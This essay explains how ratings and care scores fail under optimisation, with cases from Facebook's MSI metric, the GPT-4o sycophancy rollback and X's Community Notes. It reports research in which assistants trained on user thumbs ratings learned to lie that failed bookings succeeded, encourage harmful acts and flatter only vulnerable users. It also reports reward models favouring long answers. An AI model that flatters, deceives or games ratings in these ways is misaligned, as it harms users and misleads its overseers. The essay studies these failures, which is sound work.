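The same thing could happen to a campaign for kindness. Suppose Ruth's neighbourhood app promotes touching videos that ask people to look in on someone who lives alone. Members watch them to the end, so the recommender shows them other touching videos. A month later, their feeds are full of reunions and rescued dogs, and requests for supper are further down than before. A test would catch this if it continued after the campaign ended and recorded the help people received as well as what they watched.

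### What a browser extension can't show

A browser extension lets researchers test a new feed without the platform's permission, but the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's extension couldn't reach phones, where most social media use happens. If it reached 30% to 50% of a typical participant's use, and if the effect grows in proportion to the share of the feed that changes, then changing the whole feed on every device would have reduced polarisation by about 0.05 to 0.09 standard deviations. Both assumptions are guesses, but the effect would still be small.

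The people who write posts didn't change either. A journalist with a million readers has no reason to write differently because a few thousand of them have a different feed. Stray and colleagues think the effects would be larger if a whole platform adopted the rankers. They expect that journalists and politicians might write more constructive posts if the platform favoured them, and that less polarised users would share less polarising material, which would spread the benefit to their friends. That is plausible, but writers could also learn to sound constructive without being so, and the experiment provides no evidence either way.

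Some evidence suggests that a platform's own changes don't necessarily have larger effects. During the 2020 election, researchers working with Meta tested several changes to Facebook and Instagram, including chronological feeds, fewer reshared posts and fewer posts from like-minded sources. Meta made the changes itself, so they presumably reached people's phones too, but none affected polarisation. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's explanation is that Meta tested the wrong changes, and that bridging posts from the other side work better than just showing more of the other side. Only a platform-wide test of bridging posts could show whether that's right.

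Extensions are especially ill-suited to studying care and collaboration, because these need at least two people. Suppose an extension moves Ruth's request for supper to the top of one neighbour's feed. If he is away, nothing happens, although the same change might have worked well across the whole street. If he cooks for her, Ruth benefits most, but the researchers never surveyed her. As with the tests of Ruth's app, a fair trial would need to cover whole neighbourhoods and survey both givers and receivers.

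This may soon become easier. Several members of the Challenge team are working on GreenEarth, a project to build open-source recommenders for Bluesky and other apps that use the same underlying system. It should let people choose a prosocial feed or design their own.

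## Why does a rating get worse when it is optimised?

A care score's mistakes do little damage until somebody acts on the score. When an app ranks posts by it, posts that the score overrates take a disproportionate share of the top places, and everyone who writes posts has a reason to inflate their own scores. Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to stop tracking its construct once somebody uses it as a target.

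Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. Donald Campbell, who with Fiske devised the tests of convergent and discriminant validity, similarly argued that the more social statistics influence decisions, the more people corrupt them.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that people often treat as one: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. All four can affect a score at once, but some do much more harm than others.

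### The top-rated reply is partly lucky

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest mechanism, and no score escapes it. Suppose Ruth's neighbourhood app wants to feature the most caring reply of the week. Readers rate 100 replies, and each reply's rating is its true value plus an error, which might come from a rater's good mood or a charming photograph:

rating = value + error

We assume that value and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. How good is a reply with a rating of *m* likely to be?

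Value and error have the same distribution, so the rating gives no clue as to which of them contributed more. Their expected sizes must therefore be equal, and together they must add up to *m*:

expected value, given a rating of m = m / 2

A reply with a rating of 3 is worth 1.5 on average, and the other 1.5 is luck.

Variances of independent quantities add up, so the ratings have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the top rating averages about 2.51 × √2 = 3.55. By the same rule, the reply with the top rating has an expected true value of half that, 1.77. If the app chose by the true values instead, the expected value would be 2.51.

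The app achieves almost 30% less than a perfect judge would have, and the winning reply's rating is twice the reply's expected value. But a reply picked at random would be worth 0, so choosing by ratings still helps a lot.

The gap between rating and value widens as the best-rated reply is chosen from more candidates. With 10,000 candidates, that reply has an expected rating of 5.45 and an expected value of 2.72. A company that moved from 100 candidates to 10,000 would see its top rating rise by 1.90 on average, but the reply's value would rise by only half as much.

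More raters per reply would help by reducing the error. When value and error have different variances, the expected value is *m* multiplied by the rating's reliability, which is the share of the total variance that comes from value. With four independent raters per reply, the reliability would rise from 0.5 to 0.8, and the top reply of 100 would have an expected value of 2.24.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as what seems the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because anyone who knows how large the errors are can correct for them. The correction changes the ranking only if some replies have more ratings than others. For example, a reply with nine ratings that average 1.5 has an expected value of 1.35, so it should rank above a reply with a single rating of 2, which has an expected value of 1.

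### When a few errors are enormous

The halving rule assumes that errors follow a bell curve, in which huge errors almost never happen. Heavy-tailed distributions produce many more extreme values. A count of hearts could easily have heavy-tailed errors, if a celebrity links to one reply or a bug counts every tap a hundred times.

Suppose the true values are as before, but the errors follow a Cauchy distribution, a standard example of a heavy-tailed distribution. Half of the errors are between −1 and 1, but about 3% are above 20 or below −20.

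| Rating | Expected value, normal errors | Expected value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.1 |

With heavy-tailed errors, a higher rating predicts a higher true value up to a rating of about 2 or 3, and a lower one after that. A true value of 10 is almost impossible, whereas an error of 10 is only unusual, so a reply rated 10 is nearly always an ordinary reply with a very large error. The highest-rated of 100 replies would have a true value of only about 0.06 on average, barely more than a reply picked at random, and choosing from more replies would lower that average further.

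Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is independent of the value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the pass mark eventually brings the expected value of the items that pass back down to the average of all items. If the error's tail is light enough and value has no upper limit, expected value keeps rising with the pass mark. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows an even worse outcome, in which the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the value's and the two are negatively correlated among the top ratings.

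Whether real errors have heavy tails depends on the score. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are trained to predict how people would rate a chat assistant's answers, and found that the models' scores were mostly consistent with light tails. This is mildly reassuring, but the proof that light tails are safe also requires the errors to be independent of value, and Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably aren't. Unlike a count of hearts, which has no maximum, a five-star scale at least limits how wrong one rater can be.

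### Beyond the data, and without the cause

Extremal Goodhart happens when optimisation pushes a measure beyond the range in which anyone has observed its link with the goal. Suppose the app's records cover requests that drew up to three replies, and that the benefit of *r* replies to the person asking is 4r − 0.2r². One reply is worth 3.8, two are worth 7.2 and three are worth 10.2, which is close to a straight line of about 3.4 per reply. A designer who extended that line would expect 20 replies to be worth 68. The formula gives 0, because the time spent thanking 20 people cancels out the benefit of their replies.

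The relationship can also change abruptly. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed to measure. In the neighbourhood app, five people who reply to Ruth can agree among themselves who will cook, but if 50 people reply, each may assume that somebody else will do it.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes something that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. On streets where people know each other well, neighbours lend more ladders and also post more thank-you notes, so a sharing score could reasonably count the notes. If the app then starts prompting people for thank-you notes, they will post more notes without lending more ladders, even if no rating is extreme and nobody lies.

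A similar problem occurs with chat assistants. Informative answers tend to be both good and long, so a reward model may score answers higher just for being long. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) explains that choosing answers by these scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the (possibly untrue) story that British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it. If the neighbourhood app gave a prize to the street with the most loans, two neighbours could lend the same ladder back and forth. Comparing loans made with loans received wouldn't expose them, because both neighbours would report every loan.

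Internal Facebook documents describe several of these mechanisms in a feed with nearly three billion users.

### Facebook's points for meaningful interactions

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour posts that started conversations, especially between friends and family. *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) gave the example of a friend asking for advice. Facebook measured success internally with a points system called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI).

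Facebook set the points for interactions partly from users' opinions. Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN article on documents disclosed by the whistleblower Frances Haugen, that the company surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also ran experiments to see whether extra likes or comments led people to post more. The scale, which the team had little more than a month to produce, therefore drew on two constructs: how much an interaction meant to someone and how much more it would lead them to post.

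| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it contained at least five different words or similar units of text. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

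"You people make me sick" is five words long, enough to count as significant, so from a total stranger it earned 30 × 0.3 = 9 points. "Thinking of you" was too short to count as significant, even from a sister. A reshare with a few words added could earn 30 points, although many people in the survey put little value on having their posts reshared because they saw a reshare as between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

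Mosseri had promised to keep demoting "engagement bait", meaning posts that goad people into commenting, but an article can start a furious argument without asking anyone to comment. In autumn 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, emailed Facebook about a BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race, while BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals did poorly. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), published in the Wall Street Journal, reported that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

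Peretti had a commercial reason to complain, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13%, but Facebook's own researchers took his complaint seriously. In a memo that November, they reported that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the posts had more negative comments, and that the pattern extended well beyond BuzzFeed. Political parties described the same incentive. Parties in Spain told Facebook's researchers that they tried not to attack their opponents so harshly, but "you use what works". One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from half to 80%.

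These explanations come from the parties themselves, which have an interest in blaming an algorithm for their own insults. Angry politics also predates MSI. Nieman Lab (2021) cites a 2017 report, from before the change, that found hyper-political publishers were especially good at making their readers angry. Facebook's spokesman said more broadly that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. The documents are much better evidence that MSI rewarded hostile posts than of how much hostility it added.

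The change worked by the company's usual measures, slowing the decline in comments and mostly improving the number of people using Facebook each day. (Hagey and Horwitz report that people spent less time on the platform, but according to a research note cited by Metz, they spent more time looking at their News Feeds.) The change also brought some of the intended benefit, since people found posts shared by close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But when Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users that summer, many said their feeds had got worse.

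Causal and adversarial Goodhart probably both contributed. Friends who care about each other write long comments, but getting people to write long comments doesn't make them friends (causal), and publishers learned how to elicit such comments (adversarial).

In 2020, Facebook staff removed a boost for posts likely to travel down long chains of reshares, but only for civic and health topics, where early tests had shown that this reduced false content. When they proposed going further, Mark Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but according to a memo by the team's leader he said that "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook had introduced MSI, its "meaningful social interactions" metric, to improve relationships, and two years later it was rejecting changes that might lower it. It eventually stopped counting deleted comments and single-character comments,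 and it cut the value of an "angry" reaction from 5 points to 1.5 and then to zero.

### An assistant trained on thumbs

MSI mostly counted behaviour. OpenAI's trouble in April 2025 involved ratings in the plainest sense, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its reward signals, the scores a model learns to raise during training. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

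Thumbs ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The problem was their weight relative to the other signals. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs give them 0.6 and 0.8. If each signal counts for half the total, the honest reply wins by 0.70 to 0.65. If the thumbs count for 70%, the flattering reply wins by 0.71 to 0.66, even though both signals still give the same scores.

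OpenAI's tests before the launch missed this. The new model generally did well on standard evaluations, which run a model on prepared examples, but none of the evaluations used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the model. OpenAI says such tests rely on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it was partly checking the model against the same kind of rating it had trained the model to raise. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

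The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

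It is unclear how much of the flattery came from training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The same update changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI has said only, in an early assessment, that each change may have contributed. Outsiders can't rerun the training without the ratings to measure their effect. Other researchers have run a simpler experiment, training a model on user feedback to see what it learns.

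### Finding the users who reward flattery

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each cycle, the assistant talked to the simulated users, the users rated it, and the researchers retrained it on the results. They tried this in four settings: therapy-like conversations, help with bookings, advice about risky choices, and political questions.

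The assistant behaved well at first in almost every case, but within a few rounds it learned to do harm. In the booking task, its booking attempts always failed with an error message that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so it learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. In the therapy task, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, because those users rewarded encouragement.

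Few real people would reward a therapist for that, so the researchers reran the therapy task with users of whom only some were "gameable", meaning that an assistant could lead them to reward harmful replies. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to recognise them from hints about their character and behaved properly with the rest.

This example shows why such a small minority is enough. Suppose most people rate an honest reply 4 out of 5 and a flattering one 2, while the gameable 2% rate the honest reply 2 and the flattering one 5.

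| Assistant's behaviour | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.98 × 4 + 0.02 × 2 = 3.96 |
| Flatters everyone | 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 5 = 2.06 |
| Flatters only the gameable users | 0.98 × 4 + 0.02 × 5 = 4.02 |

Flattering every user sharply lowers the average rating, so training favours an assistant that flatters only the users least able to look after themselves. The company sees the average rise slightly, from 3.96 to 4.02, and the whole gain comes from those users. A test for general flattery would not detect this behaviour. Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did miss it, and the model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same on them as the original.

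Williams and colleagues also tried two safeguards. Mixing ordinary safety training into the process barely reduced the harm in the therapy task but improved benchmark scores, which could give a company false confidence. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. But in the booking task, the assistant stopped lying about bookings and started discouraging people from making them, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

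The researchers also asked one of the trained models to write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, so people rating that reasoning for care would have given it high scores.

The users in these experiments were all simulated, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated feedback doesn't represent real feedback in every setting. They describe the advice task, in which users enjoyed the harmful choice and then rated the assistant more highly, as unrealistic. The experiments show that this kind of training can produce targeting, but they don't show that any commercial assistant targets users. The argument about the 2% is harder to dismiss, because it assumes only that a few users reward the wrong thing and that there is some clue to who they are.

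It also gives paid raters an advantage over users that the earlier comparison left out. A model usually has no information about the particular rater who will judge its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. With a user, it can use the whole conversation to tailor its tricks to that person.

### Higher marks for worse advice

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*), studied how flattery affects people who ask an AI assistant who was right in a quarrel. They first tested 11 models, which endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*.

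The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. A preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), describes two of them in detail. In one, 804 people read about an invented quarrel and then read a reply that either endorsed the user's behaviour or didn't. In the other, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with an assistant for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a version of the assistant set up to flatter or one set up not to. All ratings were on scales from 1 to 7.

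| Effect of the flattering version, compared with the other | Invented quarrel | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 (28% lower) | −0.49 (10% lower) |
| Rated quality of the replies | 9% higher | 9% higher |

People also trusted the flattering assistant more and were more inclined to use it again. A company that chose between the two versions by user ratings would therefore have launched the one that left people less willing to apologise. This is the most direct evidence that optimising an assistant for user ratings could make it worse at something most people would call care.

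The flattering assistant rarely mentioned the other person or how things might look from their side, which may explain the effect. Style doesn't seem to have mattered, since The Decoder reports that the effect was no weaker when the assistant used a neutral, machine-like tone or when people were told that the reply came from an AI.

The experiments measured what people intended to do, not what they did. They also compared two assistants without a control group that got no advice, so part of the gap may have come from the franker assistant making people more willing to apologise. For real quarrels, the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous ones, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. Even so, the ratings leave out the other person in the quarrel, who had the most to gain from an apology.

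### Inflated and invented ratings

In the cases discussed so far, the company that wanted a higher score also controlled the algorithm. The people who receive ratings can also influence them without cheating.

Ratings become inflated when low scores have consequences for the person being rated. Suppose the neighbourhood app hides any helper whose average falls below 4.5 stars. A neighbour brings Ruth soup that is cold and late. She thinks it deserves three stars, but she knows that three stars could get him hidden, she will see him at the bus stop, and she may need him again next week, so she gives him five. If everyone reasons like this, five stars comes to mean "nothing terrible happened", and anyone who still gives an honest three is in effect punishing the helper.

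The average goes up, which looks like progress, but the score loses most of its information. Suppose good helpers used to average 4.2 and mediocre ones 3.2, with individual ratings typically about a point from the average. An app would need about 16 ratings of each helper to have an 80% chance of telling a good one from a mediocre one. After inflation, they average 4.9 and 4.8, with individual ratings typically 0.4 from the average. The app would then need about 250 ratings of each for the same chance, and few people help that many times.

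An average rating can also rise because helpers improve or the worst ones leave. Private ratings that have no consequences for the helper would help to distinguish real improvement from politeness. If public ratings rise while private ones stay flat, the rise is probably due to politeness. Care scores seem especially likely to be inflated this way, because people who receive care often depend on those who give it.

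Fake reviews are a cruder way to raise a rating. A helper with 20 genuine ratings that average 3.5 needs 40 fake five-star ratings to reach 4.5, since (20 × 3.5 + 40 × 5) / 60 = 4.5. A helper with 200 genuine ratings and the same average would need 400. Faking is easiest where real ratings are scarce, as they are for most neighbourhood favours. It is easier still if the fakes come first, because later raters tend to follow earlier ones. Collecting more ratings from the public doesn't remove the problem if the cheat can keep adding fakes at the same pace. A rival can also use fakes to lower someone's average.

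### Engagement fails too

Someone who favours ratings can fairly reply that people game engagement too. Publishers write headlines to attract clicks, and bots can easily press "like". Any recommender has to optimise something, so an argument for choosing engagement over ratings has to show that ratings get worse by more than engagement does when optimised.

The Facebook case is stronger evidence against engagement than against surveys. Surveys helped to set the weights, but the algorithm optimised for comments, reactions and reshares, and a later survey showed that users thought their feeds had got worse. This doesn't prove that surveys are inherently more robust, because nobody was optimising those survey answers, and any measure is more trustworthy when it isn't a target.

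A rating is also harder to manipulate when the platform chooses the raters. A publisher can ask its readers for comments, but it can't choose which users Facebook surveys or answer for them. Thumbs and star ratings that are open to anyone lack this protection. Predicted survey answers are only partly protected, because the model predicts them from recorded behaviour, which publishers can still influence.

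The evidence from live recommenders mildly favours surveys, since the experts in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop thought that predicted survey answers could help, though only alongside engagement. Milli and colleagues simulated their calmer feed, so publishers could not adapt their writing to it.

Sometimes ratings and engagement both fail as proxies. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated the flattering assistant higher and were more willing to use it again. Before OpenAI's launch, neither users' ratings nor their usage indicated a problem. Combining the two measures would not have helped in either case, because the same flattery raised both.

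A fair comparison of the proxies would have to optimise for each one, because how well a proxy matches value in everyday data doesn't show how well it will match value under optimisation. In the earlier table, normal and heavy-tailed errors give almost the same expected value at a rating of 1, but at a rating of 10 they give 5.0 and 0.2 respectively. A platform could randomly assign whole communities to a feed ranked by engagement or one ranked by survey answers, and run both long enough for writers to learn what ranks well in each. It would then compare the communities on something neither feed had optimised, such as how many of the people who asked for help got it. None of these studies ran such an experiment.

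## How can a score stay useful once it has consequences?

A company can limit how hard it optimizes for a care score and keep checking that the score still tracks care, but it can't make the score immune to Goodhart's law. Each remedy addresses only some of the four ways a score can fail under optimization: the top scores partly reflect luck (regressional), optimization leads to values outside past experience (extremal), the company boosts something that merely correlates with care (causal), or people game the score (adversarial). Support for several remedies comes more from arithmetic and past failures than from trials.

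### A panel that never trains the algorithm

Ruth's neighbourhood app could train its ranking on most members' answers and keep a separate panel whose answers never enter training. Burke and colleagues point out that a company can audit a recommender without feeding every measure back to the algorithm.

A separate panel works best against regressional Goodhart. Suppose the app's team tries 20 equally good versions of its ranking and collects 300 ratings of each. With the rater variance of 1.2 from the earlier examples, the top-scoring version will be about 0.12 points above the true average by chance. That version's expected advantage with a fresh panel is zero.

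The panel can also expose the other three mechanisms. If prompts for thank-you notes have raised the training score but people share no more ladders than before, panel members asked about ladders will report no improvement. Because the app picks the panel at random, a helper can't recruit friends to it.

Facebook's user surveys served roughly this purpose in 2018, when they showed that many people thought their feeds had got worse. But a warning achieves little unless someone is required to act on it, and two years later Facebook was still protecting its "meaningful social interactions" metric.

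A panel also becomes less useful as a check the more the team uses it. If the team shows all 20 versions to the panel and launches the one the panel rates highest, the winning score again includes the 0.12 points of luck. The team could save the panel for a single final check, or keep a second panel for a yearly check. A company that knows who is on the panel could also give those people better feeds, which is a good reason to let an outsider choose them.

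A separate panel also doesn't help when the question is flawed. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the flattering assistant, and a separate panel asked the same question would probably have preferred it too.

### Limits on launches

A company can use its care score as a limit instead of a goal. It pursues other goals, such as more members or faster pages, but doesn't launch any change that lowers the score by more than a set amount.

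A limit mainly helps with extremal and causal Goodhart. A team that earns a bonus for each rise in the score has a reason to prompt members for thank-you notes every day. Under a limit, extra notes earn the team nothing, so it has less reason to push the score to levels where nobody has checked what it means.

A rule that blocks a launch only when the score falls by a statistically significant amount lets a company pass by running surveys too small to detect a fall. In the earlier example, 30 ratings per version had only an 11% chance of detecting a fall of 0.2 points. A better rule requires the company to show that any fall is smaller than 0.1 points, for example. A harmless change would then need about 1,500 ratings per version to have an 80% chance of passing.

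Small losses can also add up. Twenty launches that each lower the score by 0.03 points would all pass a limit of 0.1 per launch, but together they would lower it by 0.6. To catch this, the app could leave a few randomly chosen neighbourhoods on last year's version and compare their scores with everyone else's.

A limit still leaves some pressure on the score. If most changes that increase use also reduce care, the score will overrate a disproportionate share of the changes that pass. A limit also protects the wrong thing if the measure is poor. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly refused to launch changes with a "material tradeoff" against MSI, and this limit blocked changes that might have reduced false content.

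### Measures at several levels

Causal Goodhart is easier to spot when a company measures more than one step between the algorithm and the person it should help. For Ruth's app, the company could measure the wording of replies (the item), whether a request led to help (the exchange), and whether the person was less lonely a month later (the later effect).

If compassion scores rise by 15% while the share of requests that lead to help stays at 62%, the new ranking has probably changed only the tone. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge found this pattern when it promoted compassionate posts but detected no effect on its survey measures. Satisfaction scores need a similar check. Stray and colleagues cite research that found even placebo controls, which let users adjust settings that do nothing, can raise satisfaction.

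Each measure should have its own limit, because in an average, a large rise in friendly wording could hide a fall in suppers. But more measures also produce more false alarms. If nothing has changed, ten independent measures, each tested at the 5% level, have a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result. The company should therefore decide in advance which measures can stop a launch, or it will be tempted to dismiss whichever one shows a bad result.

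Adding more measures helps little if the same trick raises all of them. Flattery, for example, can raise both ratings and usage. When an assistant gives advice about a quarrel, asking the other person involved would be a more independent check.

### New questions and new raters

Changing the question or the raters helps mostly against adversarial Goodhart. Helpers who know that members will answer "Did people here look after you?" can write "Just looking after you!" under every reply. A language model trained on the same few raters can learn what those raters like.

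One way to check is to keep a question in reserve. In January, the app might ask half its panel the usual question and the other half "Did you get what you needed?", and get average answers of 3.6 and 3.4. If the averages in December are 4.0 and 3.4, scores have risen only on the question that everyone was working towards. Care may have improved in some way that the reserve question misses, but the company should find out before treating the rise as an improvement.

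Replacing the old question outright would make the two years' scores impossible to compare, since small changes of wording can change people's answers. Asking both versions during the same month shows how much the new wording changes the answers. A company that keeps replacing its raters also loses the kind of shared understanding that Jigsaw's raters seem to have built up in their weekly meetings.

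### Predictions against fresh answers

Most users never answer a survey, so platforms rank by predicted answers. They can check the predictions by asking a random sample of users about items that currently rank near the top.

| Replies at the top of the feed | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted rating | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Average fresh rating | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Gap | 0.2 | 0.5 |

On these invented figures, the company's dashboard would show an improvement of 0.3 points that members had not experienced. A small, steady gap is normal because ranking favours items that the model overrates (regressional Goodhart). A growing gap suggests that the model is scoring content unlike its training data (extremal), that a signal is no longer linked to satisfaction (causal), or that writers are exploiting a weakness in the model (adversarial). With 300 fresh answers, the margin of error would be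 about 0.12 points, small enough to detect this change.

The questions must be about replies at the top of the feed, because predictions that are wrong there could still look accurate when averaged over all replies, including the thousands that nobody sees. The check also assumes that the fresh answers are a good guide. Where people sincerely like being flattered, their answers will agree with the predictions, and the check will not reveal the flattery.

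### Community Notes and agreement across camps

Adversarial Goodhart is hardest to handle when anyone can vote. X's Community Notes, which began in 2021 as Birdwatch, is the best-documented attempt to stop the larger side from winning automatically. Volunteers write short notes that correct a post or add context, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0).

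An early version published a note if 84% of its ratings were helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, explain that such a rule was open to coordinated abuse, and describe the formula that replaced it:

rating = constant + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The constant reflects how readily people in general call notes helpful, and the rater term reflects how lenient the individual rater is. The product is positive when the rater and note lean the same way and negative when they lean in opposite directions. The note term, which is the note's score, captures the approval that the other terms don't account for.

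The system estimates viewpoints from how people have rated other notes, without any labels for who is left-wing or right-wing. It searches for the set of numbers that best reproduces all the ratings, with a penalty on large numbers so that a few votes don't have too much influence. According to *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), X usually publishes a note only if its note term is above 0.40.

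In a simplified example, raters fall into two camps, at viewpoints +1 and −1. The constant is 0.2, all raters are equally lenient (a rater term of 0), and there is no penalty.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" from the +1 camp | 90 of 90 | 15 of 20 |
| "Helpful" from the −1 camp | 0 of 10 | 15 of 20 |
| Total | 90 of 100 | 30 of 40 |
| Note term | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Published? | No | Yes |

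Note A's average rating is 1 in one camp and 0 in the other. If *h* is the note term and *v* the note's viewpoint:

1 = 0.2 + h + v

0 = 0.2 + h − v

Adding the two equations for note A gives 1 = 0.4 + 2h, so its note term h is 0.30 and its viewpoint term v is 0.5. Note B averages 0.75 in both camps, so its v is 0 and its h is 0.55. The old 84% rule would have published A and rejected B. Another thousand approvals from the +1 camp would leave A's note term at 0.30, because the formula counts one-sided support in the viewpoint term.

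The same feature gives each camp a near-veto. If ten of B's supporters in the −1 camp changed their votes to "not helpful", that camp's average would drop to 0.25, B's note term would drop to 0.30, and X would not show the note.

X gives each person a single viewpoint number. The company's stated reason is "to avoid overfitting", and it expects to add dimensions as its data grow (*Two Fault Lines*, 2026). On X, the main division is usually political. In a neighbourhood group it might be between dog owners and cyclists, and a note that both groups liked could still divide tenants from landlords. However, Selvam and colleagues warn that with more dimensions, the system might treat people who disagree about humour or writing style as opposing camps.

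### How well has it worked?

Published notes seem to change how people respond to posts. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025), a review of four years of research, reports A/B tests by the system's own developers in which people who saw a note were 25–34% less likely to like or share the post. It also reports a later estimate that reposts fall by nearly half once a note appears.

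Of 1.85 million notes written by January 2025, only 7.9% had "helpful" status, while 4.0% were "not helpful" and 88.1% still needed more ratings, according to Selvam and colleagues. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) gives a higher figure of 11.5%, but this seems to include notes that raters agreed were unhelpful. The share of notes that earn "helpful" status fell from a peak of 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% by May 2025, according to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025).

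A low rate of publication isn't necessarily a fault, since many notes may deserve to stay hidden. False posts that go uncorrected are more worrying. In October 2026, the watchdog NewsGuard examined 189 posts on X that spread false claims about the American midterm elections, and only 13 carried a note (IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026)). The sample covers one especially partisan subject, on which agreement across camps should be rare. Agents of Influence's *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, which describes an automated note writer, similarly concludes that an accurate and neutrally worded note may still not win over enough raters.

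Notes are also slow. Truong and colleagues cite an average delay of 26 hours, while Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found an average of 65.7 hours from post to published note. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports medians of 10.4 hours until the first note is written and another 7.2 until a verdict. A few very late notes raise an average much more than a median, which may explain part of the difference. Even 15 hours is late, because a post has typically reached 80% of its audience by then, according to a study in Mohammadi and colleagues' review. In July 2026, Elon Musk said that X would start messaging people who had interacted with a post that later received a note (Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (2026)).

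Meta uses the same basic algorithm and has had similar trouble. About 6% of its proposed notes are published, and its Oversight Board concluded in 2026 that the system was too slow and open to manipulation (The Decoder's *Meta's own supervisory body warns that Community Notes are no match for AI disinformation*).

The evidence on coordinated raters is mixed. Truong and colleagues ran X's published code on simulated raters. When every rater judged every note, the algorithm missed only 1.3% of helpful notes. With ratings as sparse as they are on X, it missed more than 40% even when every rater was honest, and a minority of 5–20% bad raters could suppress helpful notes they targeted. The real system has further safeguards.

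Something similar may have happened on X itself. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to mark a note as unhelpful. The note lost its "helpful" status after about a day. Nobody can be sure that the appeal caused this, but researchers at the Tow Center found at least twenty other such appeals by that channel and another.

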